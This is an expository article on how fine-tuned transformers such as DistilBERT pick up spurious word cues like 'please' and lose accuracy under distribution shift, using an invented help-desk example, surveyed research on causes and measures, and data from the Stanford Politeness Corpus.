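# Spurious Words and Distribution Shift in Fine-Tuned Transformers such as DistilBERT

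## DistilBERT, spurious cues and distribution shift

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative reviews. A common way to build a classifier is to take a pre-trained transformer, a neural network already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. DistilBERT, which researchers at Hugging Face published in 2019, is one of the smaller transformers that people fine-tune in this way.

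Fine-tuned classifiers tend to do well on new texts from the same source as their training data and less well on texts from elsewhere. One reason is that they can rely on spurious cues, which are features of the text that correlate with a label in the training data but do not determine it. For example, if few complaints in a company's archive contain "please", a classifier can score well by treating the word as a sign that a message is not a complaint, but it will make mistakes once polite complaints arrive. This change is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it handles later.

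### From BERT to DistilBERT

DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT-base, the smaller of its two original sizes, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the numbers learned in training). It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000) and represents each token by a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer recomputes these vectors, and a token's new vector can use information from all the tokens to its left and right.

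Pre-training consists mainly of filling in blanks. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in each text at random, and the network has to predict the original tokens. The program replaces 80% of these tokens with a blank and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It does this because blanks never occur in fine-tuning, so a network trained only on blanks would face an unfamiliar kind of input. BERT was also trained to predict whether one stretch of text followed another in the source, which was true for half the pairs. The training data was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia.

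In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019), Sanh, Debut and colleagues used knowledge distillation, training a smaller "student" network to reproduce the output of its "teacher", BERT. The student keeps BERT's general design and vector width but has half as many layers. It starts from a copy of every second layer of BERT instead of random numbers, and it trains on the same corpus, but without BERT's task of judging whether two passages belong together.

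What the teacher adds can be seen in an example from the paper. For the word after "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", BERT gives high probability to "day" and "life" and small probabilities to "future", "story" and "world". The source text contains only one word at that point, so training on the text alone would treat all the others as equally wrong. BERT's probabilities grade them. The distillation loss therefore compares the two networks over the whole vocabulary:

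L_ce = −Σ tᵢ log sᵢ

where tᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and sᵢ the student's. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign.) Both sets of probabilities come from the networks' raw scores z by way of a "temperature" T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. If the teacher makes one word 9 times as likely as another at T = 1, the ratio falls to 3 at T = 2, so the less likely words count for more in the comparison. After training, T goes back to 1.

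The full training loss combines the distillation loss with BERT's fill-in-the-blank loss and a cosine loss that aligns the direction of the student's internal vectors with the teacher's. Sanh and colleagues tested the effect of removing each component on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. The average score fell by 2.96 points without the distillation loss, 1.46 without the cosine loss, and only 0.31 without the fill-in-the-blank loss. Starting from random weights instead of BERT's lowered it by 3.69. DistilBERT's performance evidently depends more on BERT's outputs and weights than on its own fill-in-the-blank training.

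| | BERT-base | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 6 |
| Parameters | 110 million | 66 million |
| Processor time for one pass over a GLUE task | 668 s | 410 s |
| GLUE average | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb), accuracy | 93.46% | 92.82% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 69.3 | 59.9 |

The abstract's claims that DistilBERT is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its language understanding come from the parameter counts, running times and GLUE averages here. The 97% is an average across tasks with uneven losses. DistilBERT scores less than a point below BERT on film reviews but more than nine points below it on RTE. GLUE scores also don't measure performance on unfamiliar text, which Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues found distillation can harm in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020).

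### Fine-tuning a classifier

BERT places a special marker in front of every text, and the last layer's vector at that position, C, represents the whole text. For classification, BERT is given a classification head, which is a matrix W with one row of 768 weights for each label. Multiplying C by W gives one score per label, a softmax (the formula above with T = 1) turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. With two labels, the head has only 1,536 weights. Fine-tuning adjusts these and all the pre-trained parameters together. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the training data for each GLUE task, and they reported that any result in their paper could be reproduced in an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised processor.

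They also remark that C is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until fine-tuning has taken place. So the labelled examples largely decide what goes into it. Ordinary training, which researchers also know as empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters θ with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

minimise (1/n) Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a text and yᵢ its label. Nothing in this average separates an error that the network avoids by representing what a message is about from one that it avoids by detecting a single word. (Why fine-tuning so often settles on the word is a matter for theory.)

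Small fine-tuned classifiers are still used alongside large language models in 2026, mainly because they cost so little to run. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) estimated that classifying a million film reviews would cost $12.44 with DistilBERT, compared with $843 to $2,120 for prompting GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. DistilBERT scored nearly four points below the better of the two on those reviews but above both at sorting news by topic. A firm can also run DistilBERT on its own machines, which avoids sending customers' messages to an outside provider.

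### Spurious cues and politeness markers

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey, found that researchers define "spurious" in two ways. More commonly, a spurious feature is one that correlates with the label but has no causal effect on it. Others use the term for a prediction rule that works for most examples but fails in general. The two definitions usually pick out the same words, though the causal wording can mislead. Suppose that a company's angry customers write "please" less often. The word has no effect on whether a message is a complaint, but it still helps predict the label, so a classifier that uses it will make fewer errors on that company's mail. Relying on the word becomes harmful when the classifier is used on mail from customers with other habits.

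A much-studied case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues recount in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are far more common in contradictions in the crowdsourced training data for this task. A negation can be part of a real contradiction, but many sentences containing "never" don't contradict the sentence they are paired with.

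A politeness marker is a word or phrase that conventionally signals politeness. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, list thanks, apologies, greetings, "please" and indirect forms such as "could you" among the markers they extracted automatically from requests between Wikipedia editors. A program can find markers, but politeness is a reader's judgement, and the two do not always match. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) treats "please" as the standard marker but notes that a sentence beginning with it may sound like an order. The same study counts "pls" and "plz" as forms of the word, so an experiment that deletes only "please" may leave part of the cue in place.

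Whether a marker is spurious depends on the task. The word "please" is relevant evidence for classifying politeness, but it is spurious for classifying complaints, where it reflects the writers' habits.

### An invented help desk

In this invented example, a help desk sorts messages into complaints and others, with 1,000 of each in the training data. "Please" occurs in 100 of the complaints and 600 of the others. The classifier uses only this word, filing messages that contain it under others and the rest under complaints. The company then applies the classifier to a new domain, another department's mail, which also has 1,000 messages of each class but has "please" in 700 of the complaints.

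| Group | Training domain | New domain | One-word classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints with "please" | 100 | 700 | always wrong |
| Complaints without "please" | 900 | 300 | always right |
| Others with "please" | 600 | 600 | always right |
| Others without "please" | 400 | 400 | always wrong |
| Accuracy | 75% | 45% | |

In the training domain the classifier is right on 900 + 600 of 2,000 messages, or 75%. In the new domain it is right on 300 + 600 of 2,000, or 45%, which is worse than tossing a coin. It gets every polite complaint wrong in both domains. Overall accuracy falls because the number of messages in each of the four groups changed, while the classifier and its accuracy within each group stayed the same.

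By Bayes' rule, the probability that a message containing "please" comes from the others is their share of messages times the frequency of "please" among them, divided by its overall frequency. This is 0.5 × 0.60/0.35, or 86%, in the training domain and 0.5 × 0.60/0.65, or 46%, in the new domain. The others write exactly as before, but the word no longer helps the classifier identify them because complainers now use it more.

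### Forms of distribution shift

A distribution over texts x and labels y has two parts: p(x), how often each text occurs, and p(y|x), which label goes with a given text. In covariate shift only p(x) changes, while in concept shift p(y|x) changes, so the same text should get a different label. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Both parts can change at once.

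That review calls concept shift "label shift", but *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "label shift" for a change in how common each class is while the texts within each class stay alike. The terms "concept shift" and "change in class shares" are safer.

At the help desk, the class shares are equal in both domains. If a person would file any given message the same way in either department, the move is a covariate shift, which ought to be the easiest kind to handle. But the one-word classifier's input is effectively just the word, and the correct label for a message with that word has changed from "other" to "complaint". A spurious cue can therefore turn a covariate shift into a concept shift for a model that relies on it.

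Domain shift is a distribution shift caused by a change of source, topic, genre or community. According to the 2022 review, "domain" has no precise definition, but it usually means a collection of texts with a common subject or style. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets that uses DistilBERT as its standard text model, distinguishes two settings. In domain generalisation, the test data come from domains absent from training, such as reviews by new users. In subpopulation shift, every group in the test data also occurs in training, but in different proportions. The help-desk table shows a pure subpopulation shift. A real second department would also bring new products and vocabulary, which would make the two kinds of shift hard to separate.

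*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) further divides subpopulation shift into four kinds. In the first, "spurious correlation", a cue is tied to a label in training but not in the test data, which is roughly what happens at the help desk. In the others, some value of the cue is rare in training, some value is missing from training, or one of the classes is rare. Real datasets mix these kinds. Sagawa and colleagues use the inference dataset MultiNLI as an example of spurious correlation, but Yang and colleagues classify it as a case of a rare cue. Whether a method for one kind of shift should help on a given dataset can therefore depend on which classification one accepts.

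### Measures

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data like the training data, normally examples from the same collection that the developers set aside for testing. The film-review scores above are all in-distribution. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data that differ from the training data. The gap between the two is the usual measure of how much a shift hurts performance. At the help desk, it is 75 − 45 = 30 points.

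The drop in accuracy can exaggerate the effect of distribution shift because, as Koh and colleagues point out, the new data may simply be harder. In one of their datasets, photographs of wheat fields, some regions plant more densely, and any model would find fewer of the wheat heads there. They recommend comparing models on the same test data, with one of them trained on data from the new domain. In the help-desk example, the best one-word rule for the new department is the reverse of the old one, and it is right on 700 + 400 of 2,000 messages, or 55%. Carrying the wrong rule across therefore accounts for only 10 of the 30 points lost. The other 20 are lost because "please" is a weak predictor in the new department, whether it is taken as a sign of a complaint or of the opposite. This comparison needs plenty of labelled data from the new domain, which is usually lacking, and Koh and colleagues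 often had to use less ideal comparisons.

Worst-group accuracy can be measured without a second domain. Sagawa and colleagues form one group for every combination of label and cue, compute the accuracy in each, and report the lowest. In the help desk example, the lowest is 0% in both domains, so measuring it would have exposed the one-word classifier before anyone moved it. In their experiment with BERT on MultiNLI, average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%. The groups have to come from held-out data, because the same model was 99.9% accurate on even its worst group of training examples.

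Worst-group accuracy can only be measured if someone suspects the cue in advance and marks which texts contain it. The relevant group is often tiny. A test set of 200 messages from the first department would hold about ten polite complaints, so each mistake would change the group's accuracy by about ten percentage points. Yang and colleagues also found that raising worst-group accuracy can lower other scores, including worst-case precision (precision is the share of messages given a label that were labeled correctly). For example, a help desk classifier that labels every polite message a complaint would catch the polite complaints but send staff many false ones.

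A low score in one group may have a cause other than the cue. Polite complaints, for example, might be harder to recognise because their wording is milder throughout. Better evidence comes from a counterfactual pair, two versions of a text that differ by a small edit, made either to change the label or to change only the cue. The flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes when only the cue changes. For the one-word classifier it is 100%. A classifier that calls everything a complaint has a flip rate of zero but is useless, so the flip rate means little without accuracy. The edits also need checking, because Wang and colleagues cite work in which many supposedly harmless edits changed a text's correct label or left human raters in disagreement about it.

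The obvious remedy is to add counterexamples, which are training examples that contain the cue but don't have its usual label. In the help desk data, these are the 100 polite complaints. Data augmentation adds altered or newly written examples to the training data. Making "please" as common among complaints as among the other messages would take 1,250 extra polite complaints (1,350 of 2,250, or 60%). Complaints would then outnumber the other messages by more than two to one, creating a class imbalance.

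## Theories of why fine-tuning picks up single words

Ordinary training doesn't favour representing what a message is about over detecting "please", so something else must explain why fine-tuned transformers so often rely on that word. Researchers have looked for the explanation in how people collect data, what pre-training makes easy to extract from a text, and how gradient descent proceeds. Others study how the texts and labels came about, which matters for deciding what a classifier should do instead.

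### Biased data

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that understanding language means combining many words, each of which carries little information on its own. It calls a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, p(y|xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ. A film review containing "amazing" may be negative because of negation or sarcasm, so a competent reader would not decide on that word alone. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and positive reviews.

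Real datasets are full of such correlations. Gardner and colleagues model their origin as rejection sampling. Imagine a person who draws examples from an unbiased pool, where texts with a certain word are split evenly between label 1 and label 0. Whenever the word turns up with label 0, the person throws the example away with probability r and draws again. All the label-1 texts with the word survive, but only a share 1 − r of the label-0 texts do. Among the surviving texts with the word, the share with label 1 is therefore

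p = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

At the help desk, 600 of the 700 messages with "please" are not complaints, so p = 0.857 and r = 0.83, as if someone had discarded five of every six complaints containing "please". Gardner and colleagues use the model to approximate the result of many habits, such as giving crowdworkers instructions that prime them to use particular words. They don't claim that anyone builds datasets by discarding examples this way.

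To find words whose correlation is too strong to be chance, they use a standard test for a proportion:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. For "please", n = 700, p = 0.857 and p₀ = 0.5. The denominator is 0.5/√700 = 0.0189, so z = 0.357/0.0189 ≈ 18.9. This is far above the strict threshold that Gardner and colleagues set, a z of about 5, which corresponds to a 1% significance level corrected for testing 28,000 words at once.

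A word can have a high z because it correlates strongly with a label or because it is very common. With two labels, a word that occurs 10,000 times reaches the threshold at p = 0.525, while a word that occurs 20 times cannot reach it even if all 20 texts have the same label. In SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the top-scoring words include "for", "to" and "there", which few people would have suspected.

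Collecting more data from the same source does not reduce the bias. Ten times as many messages from the same customers would leave p at 0.857 and raise z to about 60. The bias would be easier to detect, but the word would be as useful to a classifier as before, so the number of flagged words is a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes. Recruiting more writers helps only to the extent that their habits differ, because habits they share, for instance from reading the same instructions, remain in the data.

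Gardner and colleagues also checked whether models respond to these words. They gave two fine-tuned relatives of BERT single words instead of sentence pairs. For each label, they compared the probability the model gave that label on the 50 words with the highest z and on the 50 with the lowest. ALBERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, gave the label a higher probability on the high-scoring words, by 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". For RoBERTa, fine-tuned on RTE, the difference for "follows" was only 2.2 points. They suggest that the difference was smaller because RTE has about a hundredth as much data as SNLI, though the model differed too. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same word within a sentence.

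### Correlations that come from meaning

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that some of these correlations are legitimate. Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but they would be unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" also keeps the sentiment positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

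He makes the point precise with a toy grammar in which every review names a food, then has a verb with or without a negation, then an adjective. The food correlates with the label if pizza gets better reviews than sushi, and the negation does if unhappy reviewers write "not" more often than happy ones. The adjective can correlate with the label even if neither is true. If nine in ten reviewers, happy or unhappy, avoid negation, adjectives like "delicious" occur in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones (as "not delicious"), even without biased data collection. All three correlations vanish together only if the food has no relation to the label and happy and unhappy reviewers each use negation exactly half the time, which real writers don't do.

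In that perfectly balanced case, neither "not" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. So a word can matter to the correct label without being correlated with it. At the help desk, the z-test would flag "please" because it correlates strongly with the label, even though it is irrelevant to the correct label. The test would probably also flag "broken", which is relevant. Eisenstein concludes that only someone who knows the domain can tell relevant words from irrelevant ones.

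Part of this dispute is about aims. Gardner and colleagues grant that using "amazing" helps a system that only has to classify reviews accurately, but they object to it when the task is meant to test whether a machine understands language. A help desk wants accurate sorting, so a high z is only a reason to inspect a word.

### Ease of extraction

Biased data makes "please" available as a cue, but it doesn't explain why a network would use the word when the rest of the message predicts the label better. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) opens with a similar puzzle. BERT, fine-tuned for natural language inference, tends to predict that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. In 90% of the training examples with such overlap, the first sentence was labelled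 as implying the second. Yet other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with more than 90% accuracy, so the vectors contained the information needed for a better answer.

Lovering and colleagues propose that whether a model learns to use the intended feature during fine-tuning depends on how easy that feature is to extract from the pre-trained network, compared with the cue, and on how many counterexamples the training data contains.

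They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values to someone who already has the texts. The procedure trains a classifier on a first block of examples and uses its predictions to encode the next block. It then adds that block to the training data and repeats the process. Accurate predictions make the values cheap to encode, so a feature that a classifier learns from few examples has a low total. The relative extractability of the intended feature is

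MDL(cue) / MDL(intended feature)

and a value below 1 means that the cue is easier to extract.

In an artificial task, they trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the cue was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which took 0.3 kilobits, the network ignored the cue as soon as 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the intended feature was a match between the first and last numbers, which took 398 kilobits, the network kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples.

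They then fine-tuned BERT and several other models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 20 generated datasets. In some of these, the cue was a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, while "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is ungrammatical because its negation is in the wrong place, so a model that relies only on the presence of a negation misclassifies it. For each dataset, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model classified almost perfectly. The rank correlation between this share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the models needed, and they needed none when it was clearly easier.

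These correlations are strong for BERT and RoBERTa, but they come from 20 datasets of template sentences, and Lovering and colleagues state that they have not shown extractability to be the cause. The method is also somewhat circular, because they estimated the MDL of the intended feature by training a model to tell counterexamples from sentences with both the feature and the cue, which is close to the skill they were trying to predict.

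On this account, how much the help-desk model relies on "please" depends on how readily the pre-trained network represents dissatisfaction. The word is present in the input, but the network usually has to infer dissatisfaction from several words together. The 100 polite complaints make up 5% of the training data, which might be plenty or far too little. DistilBERT has half of BERT's layers, so it may represent dissatisfaction less readily and need more polite complaints, but Lovering and colleagues did not test that model.

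If this account is right, a model that relies on a cue may still have the abilities it needs to perform better. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) gives some evidence of this in transformers trained on artificial tasks. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate on data with a spurious cue, removing just 5 to 15 neurons improved performance on the original task and lowered it on the new one. Fine-tuning seems to have added a thin "wrapper" that used the cue and left most of the earlier ability in place. It is less certain that the same happens in a model pre-trained on ordinary text.

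### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient-based training to find simple functions even when more complex ones fit the data equally well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call a feature simpler if its decision boundary, the dividing line between the classes, needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature.

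Shah and colleagues stacked two pictures into a single image. A handwritten zero always appeared with a car, and a one always appeared with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. After training, shuffling the digits between images reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made essentially no difference, so the networks had learned nothing usable from the vehicles. On synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less well than the others.

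Shah and colleagues worked with images and synthetic data, not with pre-trained language models, so their results may not carry over to "please", even though a rule that looks for one word is about as simple as a text classifier can be. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a rigorous definition and proof for networks with one hidden layer, which are still very different from transformers. Pre-training also changes which features are simple, since a feature that is complicated to compute from raw text may be easy to compute from a transformer's vectors. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier image experiments in which networks, given two equally predictive features, typically favoured the one that was easier to decode from the network before training began.

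Simplicity bias is not always harmful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that image classifiers tend to perform better when the strength of the bias suits the task.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a more specific mechanism, in which learning one feature removes most of the training signal for another. With the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the correct label's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives that label. An untrained two-class classifier gives each label a probability of about 0.5, so every example starts with a gradient of about 0.5. If the classifier learns a cue that raises the correct label's probability to 0.99, the gradient falls to 0.01. Features that the network learns more slowly then get only one-fiftieth of the original signal from that example.

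The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features starving rarer ones. In its example, a network was trained on pictures of cats and dogs in which the light intensity gave away the class. The network failed to learn other details in the pictures, such as whiskers. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition, in which feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. The paper proves that this happens in a very wide network that can be treated as linear in its parameters, when two features have unequal strength and their learning is coupled.

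At the help desk, starvation from "please" could remove about 27% of the gradient for learning a second feature that always matches the label. At the start of training, the 2,000 messages contribute a total gradient of 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000 towards learning that feature. Once the classifier has learned the best probabilities available from "please" alone, it assigns 0.857 to "other" if the word is present and 0.692 to "complaint" if it is absent. The messages with "please" then contribute 600 × 0.143 + 100 × 0.857 = 171, and those without it contribute 900 × 0.308 + 400 × 0.692 = 554. The total is 725, about 73% of the original gradient. A cue that is right 99% of the time would leave only 4%.

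A single weak cue like "please" should therefore slow the learning of better features only a little. Severe starvation requires a nearly perfect cue, or many weak ones that together predict the label almost perfectly. *Gradient Starvation* points out that ignoring weaker features can also be useful, because it can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is as reliable in the test data as in the training data.

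*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines the strength of the cue with the bias in the data. In its toy linear model, the cue dominates learning if

βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

where βₛ is the strength of the cue, β_c the strength of the intended feature, and α the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. At the help desk α is 1,500/2,000 = 0.75, so "please" would have to be more than twice as strong as the intended feature. If α were 0.95, it would need to be only 11% stronger.

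### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can classify the polite complaints correctly during training by memorising them, as BERT seems to have done with its weakest group in MultiNLI. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this behaviour in overparameterised models, which are large enough to fit every training example.

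Such a model can reach zero training error by using the intended feature and memorising the examples where that feature is unclear, or by using the cue and memorising the counterexamples. Their analysis suggests that training favours the solution with less to memorise. The "please" rule leaves 500 exceptions at the help desk, so by this reasoning training would favour it only if the intended feature left more than 500 examples to memorise. If the cue had only ten exceptions, the intended feature would have to leave fewer than ten to be favoured.

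In their main experiments, Sagawa and colleagues gave examples from small groups extra weight. On photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlated with gender, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%. In simulations, increasing network size no longer raised this error when the groups were balanced or the cue was sufficiently uninformative.

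The evidence does not show that a small model such as DistilBERT is safer. Without the extra weights, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) used ordinary training throughout and found that larger pre-trained versions of BERT did better on MultiNLI's worst group. *AGRO* (2022) also reports higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI for larger or better pre-trained models, but the gap between worst-group and average accuracy stayed the same. For question answering, *Think Twice* (2023) found that more pre-training data and more parameters generally reduced reliance on spurious cues, with some exceptions.

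### Causal structure

What it would mean for a classifier to ignore politeness depends on how the messages got their labels. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a classifier f counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if changing Z, and whatever Z affects in the text, never changes the prediction:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

If Z is the writer's politeness, X(z) and X(z′) are the polite and blunt versions of the same message. A company normally has only one version, so Veitch and colleagues work out what invariance implies for observable data.

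They distinguish two causal directions. The text can cause the label, as when readers decide whether a review is helpful, or the label can cause the text, as when someone has a star rating in mind and writes a review to explain it. In both cases, Z can correlate with the label without affecting it. One possible reason is confounding, where something else influences both. Business customers, for example, might write more politely and also have fewer problems. Another is selection, where a message's chance of entering the data depends on both. An archive might keep only the complaints that staff passed on to a manager, and staff might pass on mostly the rude ones. Gardner and colleagues' rejection sampling is a form of selection.

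An invariant classifier has to satisfy a different condition in each case:

| How the data arose | Condition on the predictions |
|---|---|
| Label causes text | Independent of Z among texts with the same label |
| Text causes label, with confounding only | Independent of Z over all texts |
| Text causes label, with selection only | Independent of Z among texts with the same label, if the association is purely spurious |

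The conditions generally conflict. For example, a help-desk classifier that labels every message correctly might label as complaints 100 of the 700 messages with "please" (14%) and 900 of the 1,300 without it (69%). Its predictions depend on "please" over all messages but not within each class, since it labels every complaint a complaint with or without the word. To meet the overall condition, it would have to misclassify some messages.

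Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with a penalty for violating either the overall condition or the within-label condition. In one experiment, where the label causes the text, they altered "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that these words carried an artificial cue to the star rating. The within-label penalty reduced the flip rate to 1.4% with little loss of accuracy. The overall penalty lowered it only to 2.8% at best and seriously reduced accuracy. In another dataset where the label causes the text, the overall penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the cue than it was with no penalty. The within-label penalty also raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, whose writers composed sentences to fit a given label, while the overall penalty did not.

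In practice, it can be hard to decide which case applies. If customers write in order to complain, the label causes the text, but if a clerk reads each message and decides where to file it, the text causes the label. Eisenstein notes that many language tasks can be framed either way. A model can also satisfy the right condition without being invariant, because the condition applies to whole groups of texts, while invariance must hold for each text. Full invariance can also reduce accuracy, since the model must ignore any part of the text that politeness affects, even a part that helps predict the label in every domain.

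### Where the accounts disagree

The experiments of Lovering and colleagues are evidence that a cue's effect depends on more than its correlation with the label, so two cues with identical counts in the training data need not affect a given model equally. At the same share of counterexamples, their models made more errors when the intended feature was harder to extract. Biased data may still be the source of the correlation. A direct test would be to fine-tune several pre-trained models on the same messages, with the same training settings, and compare their flip rates for "please". Any consistent difference would have to come from the models.

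Ease of extraction and training dynamics are harder to separate as explanations, because both predict that the model will rely on an easy cue. Testing them requires different interventions. Lovering and colleagues suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes the intended feature easier to extract. If the flip rate then fell after fine-tuning on unchanged data, extractability would be a cause and not just a correlate. To test for gradient starvation, one would change only the loss and keep the data and starting weights the same. *Gradient Starvation* proposes a penalty on large output scores, which prevents a strong cue from suppressing the learning of weaker features. If the penalty lowered the flip rate, training dynamics would be at least part of the cause.

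The disagreement about model size persists because a larger pre-trained model usually has better representations as well as more room to memorise. Holding the representation fixed and enlarging only the classifier would separate these effects. Sagawa and colleagues did this with photographs of birds whose backgrounds correlated with the type of bird. With extra weight on small groups, a small classifier had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while classifiers large enough to fit all the data had at least 42.4%. When Pham and colleagues used a similar set-up with ordinary training, worst-group error fell as the classifier grew and levelled off near 50%. At least on these images, whether a larger classifier increases worst-group error depends on the training objective. The equivalent test for text would freeze DistilBERT and vary the size of the classifier on top.

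No statistic from a single training set can show whether a word's correlation with a label is legitimate. It helps to check whether people label a message differently when the word is removed, and whether the correlation holds in other data. Eisenstein expects correlations that come from word meanings to be more stable across domains than those that come from which people happen to write about which topics. If he is right, "broken" should predict complaints in nearly every department, while the association between "please" and non-complaints should weaken or reverse in some departments.

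## What text collections show about politeness markers

The help desk's figures are invented, but several public collections record real uses of "please", "sorry" and "thank you". Most research on these words uses politeness itself as the label, so the words are partial evidence for the label, whereas they can be spurious cues for labels such as complaint, toxicity or urgency. Data labelled for politeness can show how much the meaning of "please" depends on the rest of the message, and how well a classifier trained on one community's messages works on another's, but not that a complaint classifier relies on the word.

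### The Stanford Politeness Corpus

The standard collection is the Stanford Politeness Corpus, which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues published in 2013. It has 10,957 labelled requests, 4,353 from messages between Wikipedia editors and 6,604 from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each request is two sentences long and ends with a question. Five US residents rated each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had sent it by email. Since people use sliders differently, the researchers rescaled each person's ratings before averaging the five. The final scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7.

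These are the averages for Wikipedia requests that contain each marker:

| Marker | Average politeness | Share in the most polite quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude ("I really appreciate…") | +0.87 | 78% |
| "Please" inside a sentence | +0.49 | 57% |
| "Could you" or "would you" | +0.47 | 52% |
| Apology ("Sorry to bother you") | +0.36 | 53% |
| "Can you" or "will you" | +0.09 | 27% |
| "Please" at the start of a sentence | −0.30 | 22% |
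| A random request | 0 | 25% |

Even the better markers are imperfect signs of politeness. Of the requests with "please" inside a sentence, 43% fall outside the most polite quarter. A text can also be polite without any of these words. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey, gives "I think you might be mistaken" as a polite version of "You are wrong".

The raters often disagreed about which side of neutral a request fell on. All five agreed on 62% of the least polite quarter of Wikipedia requests and 51% of the most polite quarter, but on only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues therefore left those two quarters out of their classification experiments, and later studies did the same. Accuracy figures for this corpus come from the clear cases, so they probably overstate how well the same classifiers would do on ordinary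 mail.

### The position of "please"

The score for "please" is positive or negative depending on where the word appears in the sentence. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues attribute this to the constructions it appears in. Inside a sentence, "please" can be part of an indirect request, as in "Could you please say more", which softens the demand. At the start, it typically introduces a command, as in "Please do not remove warnings", whose directness can make the courtesy seem insincere.

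The evidence for the negative score is weaker than for the positive one. The negative score is significant only at the lowest of the paper's three levels, and the 22% share in the most polite quarter does not differ significantly from 25%. The design of the corpus may also affect the result. The request has to end in a question mark, so a plain "Please send a replacement." cannot serve as the request. Customers often write such sentences to help desks, and readers may not find them rude.

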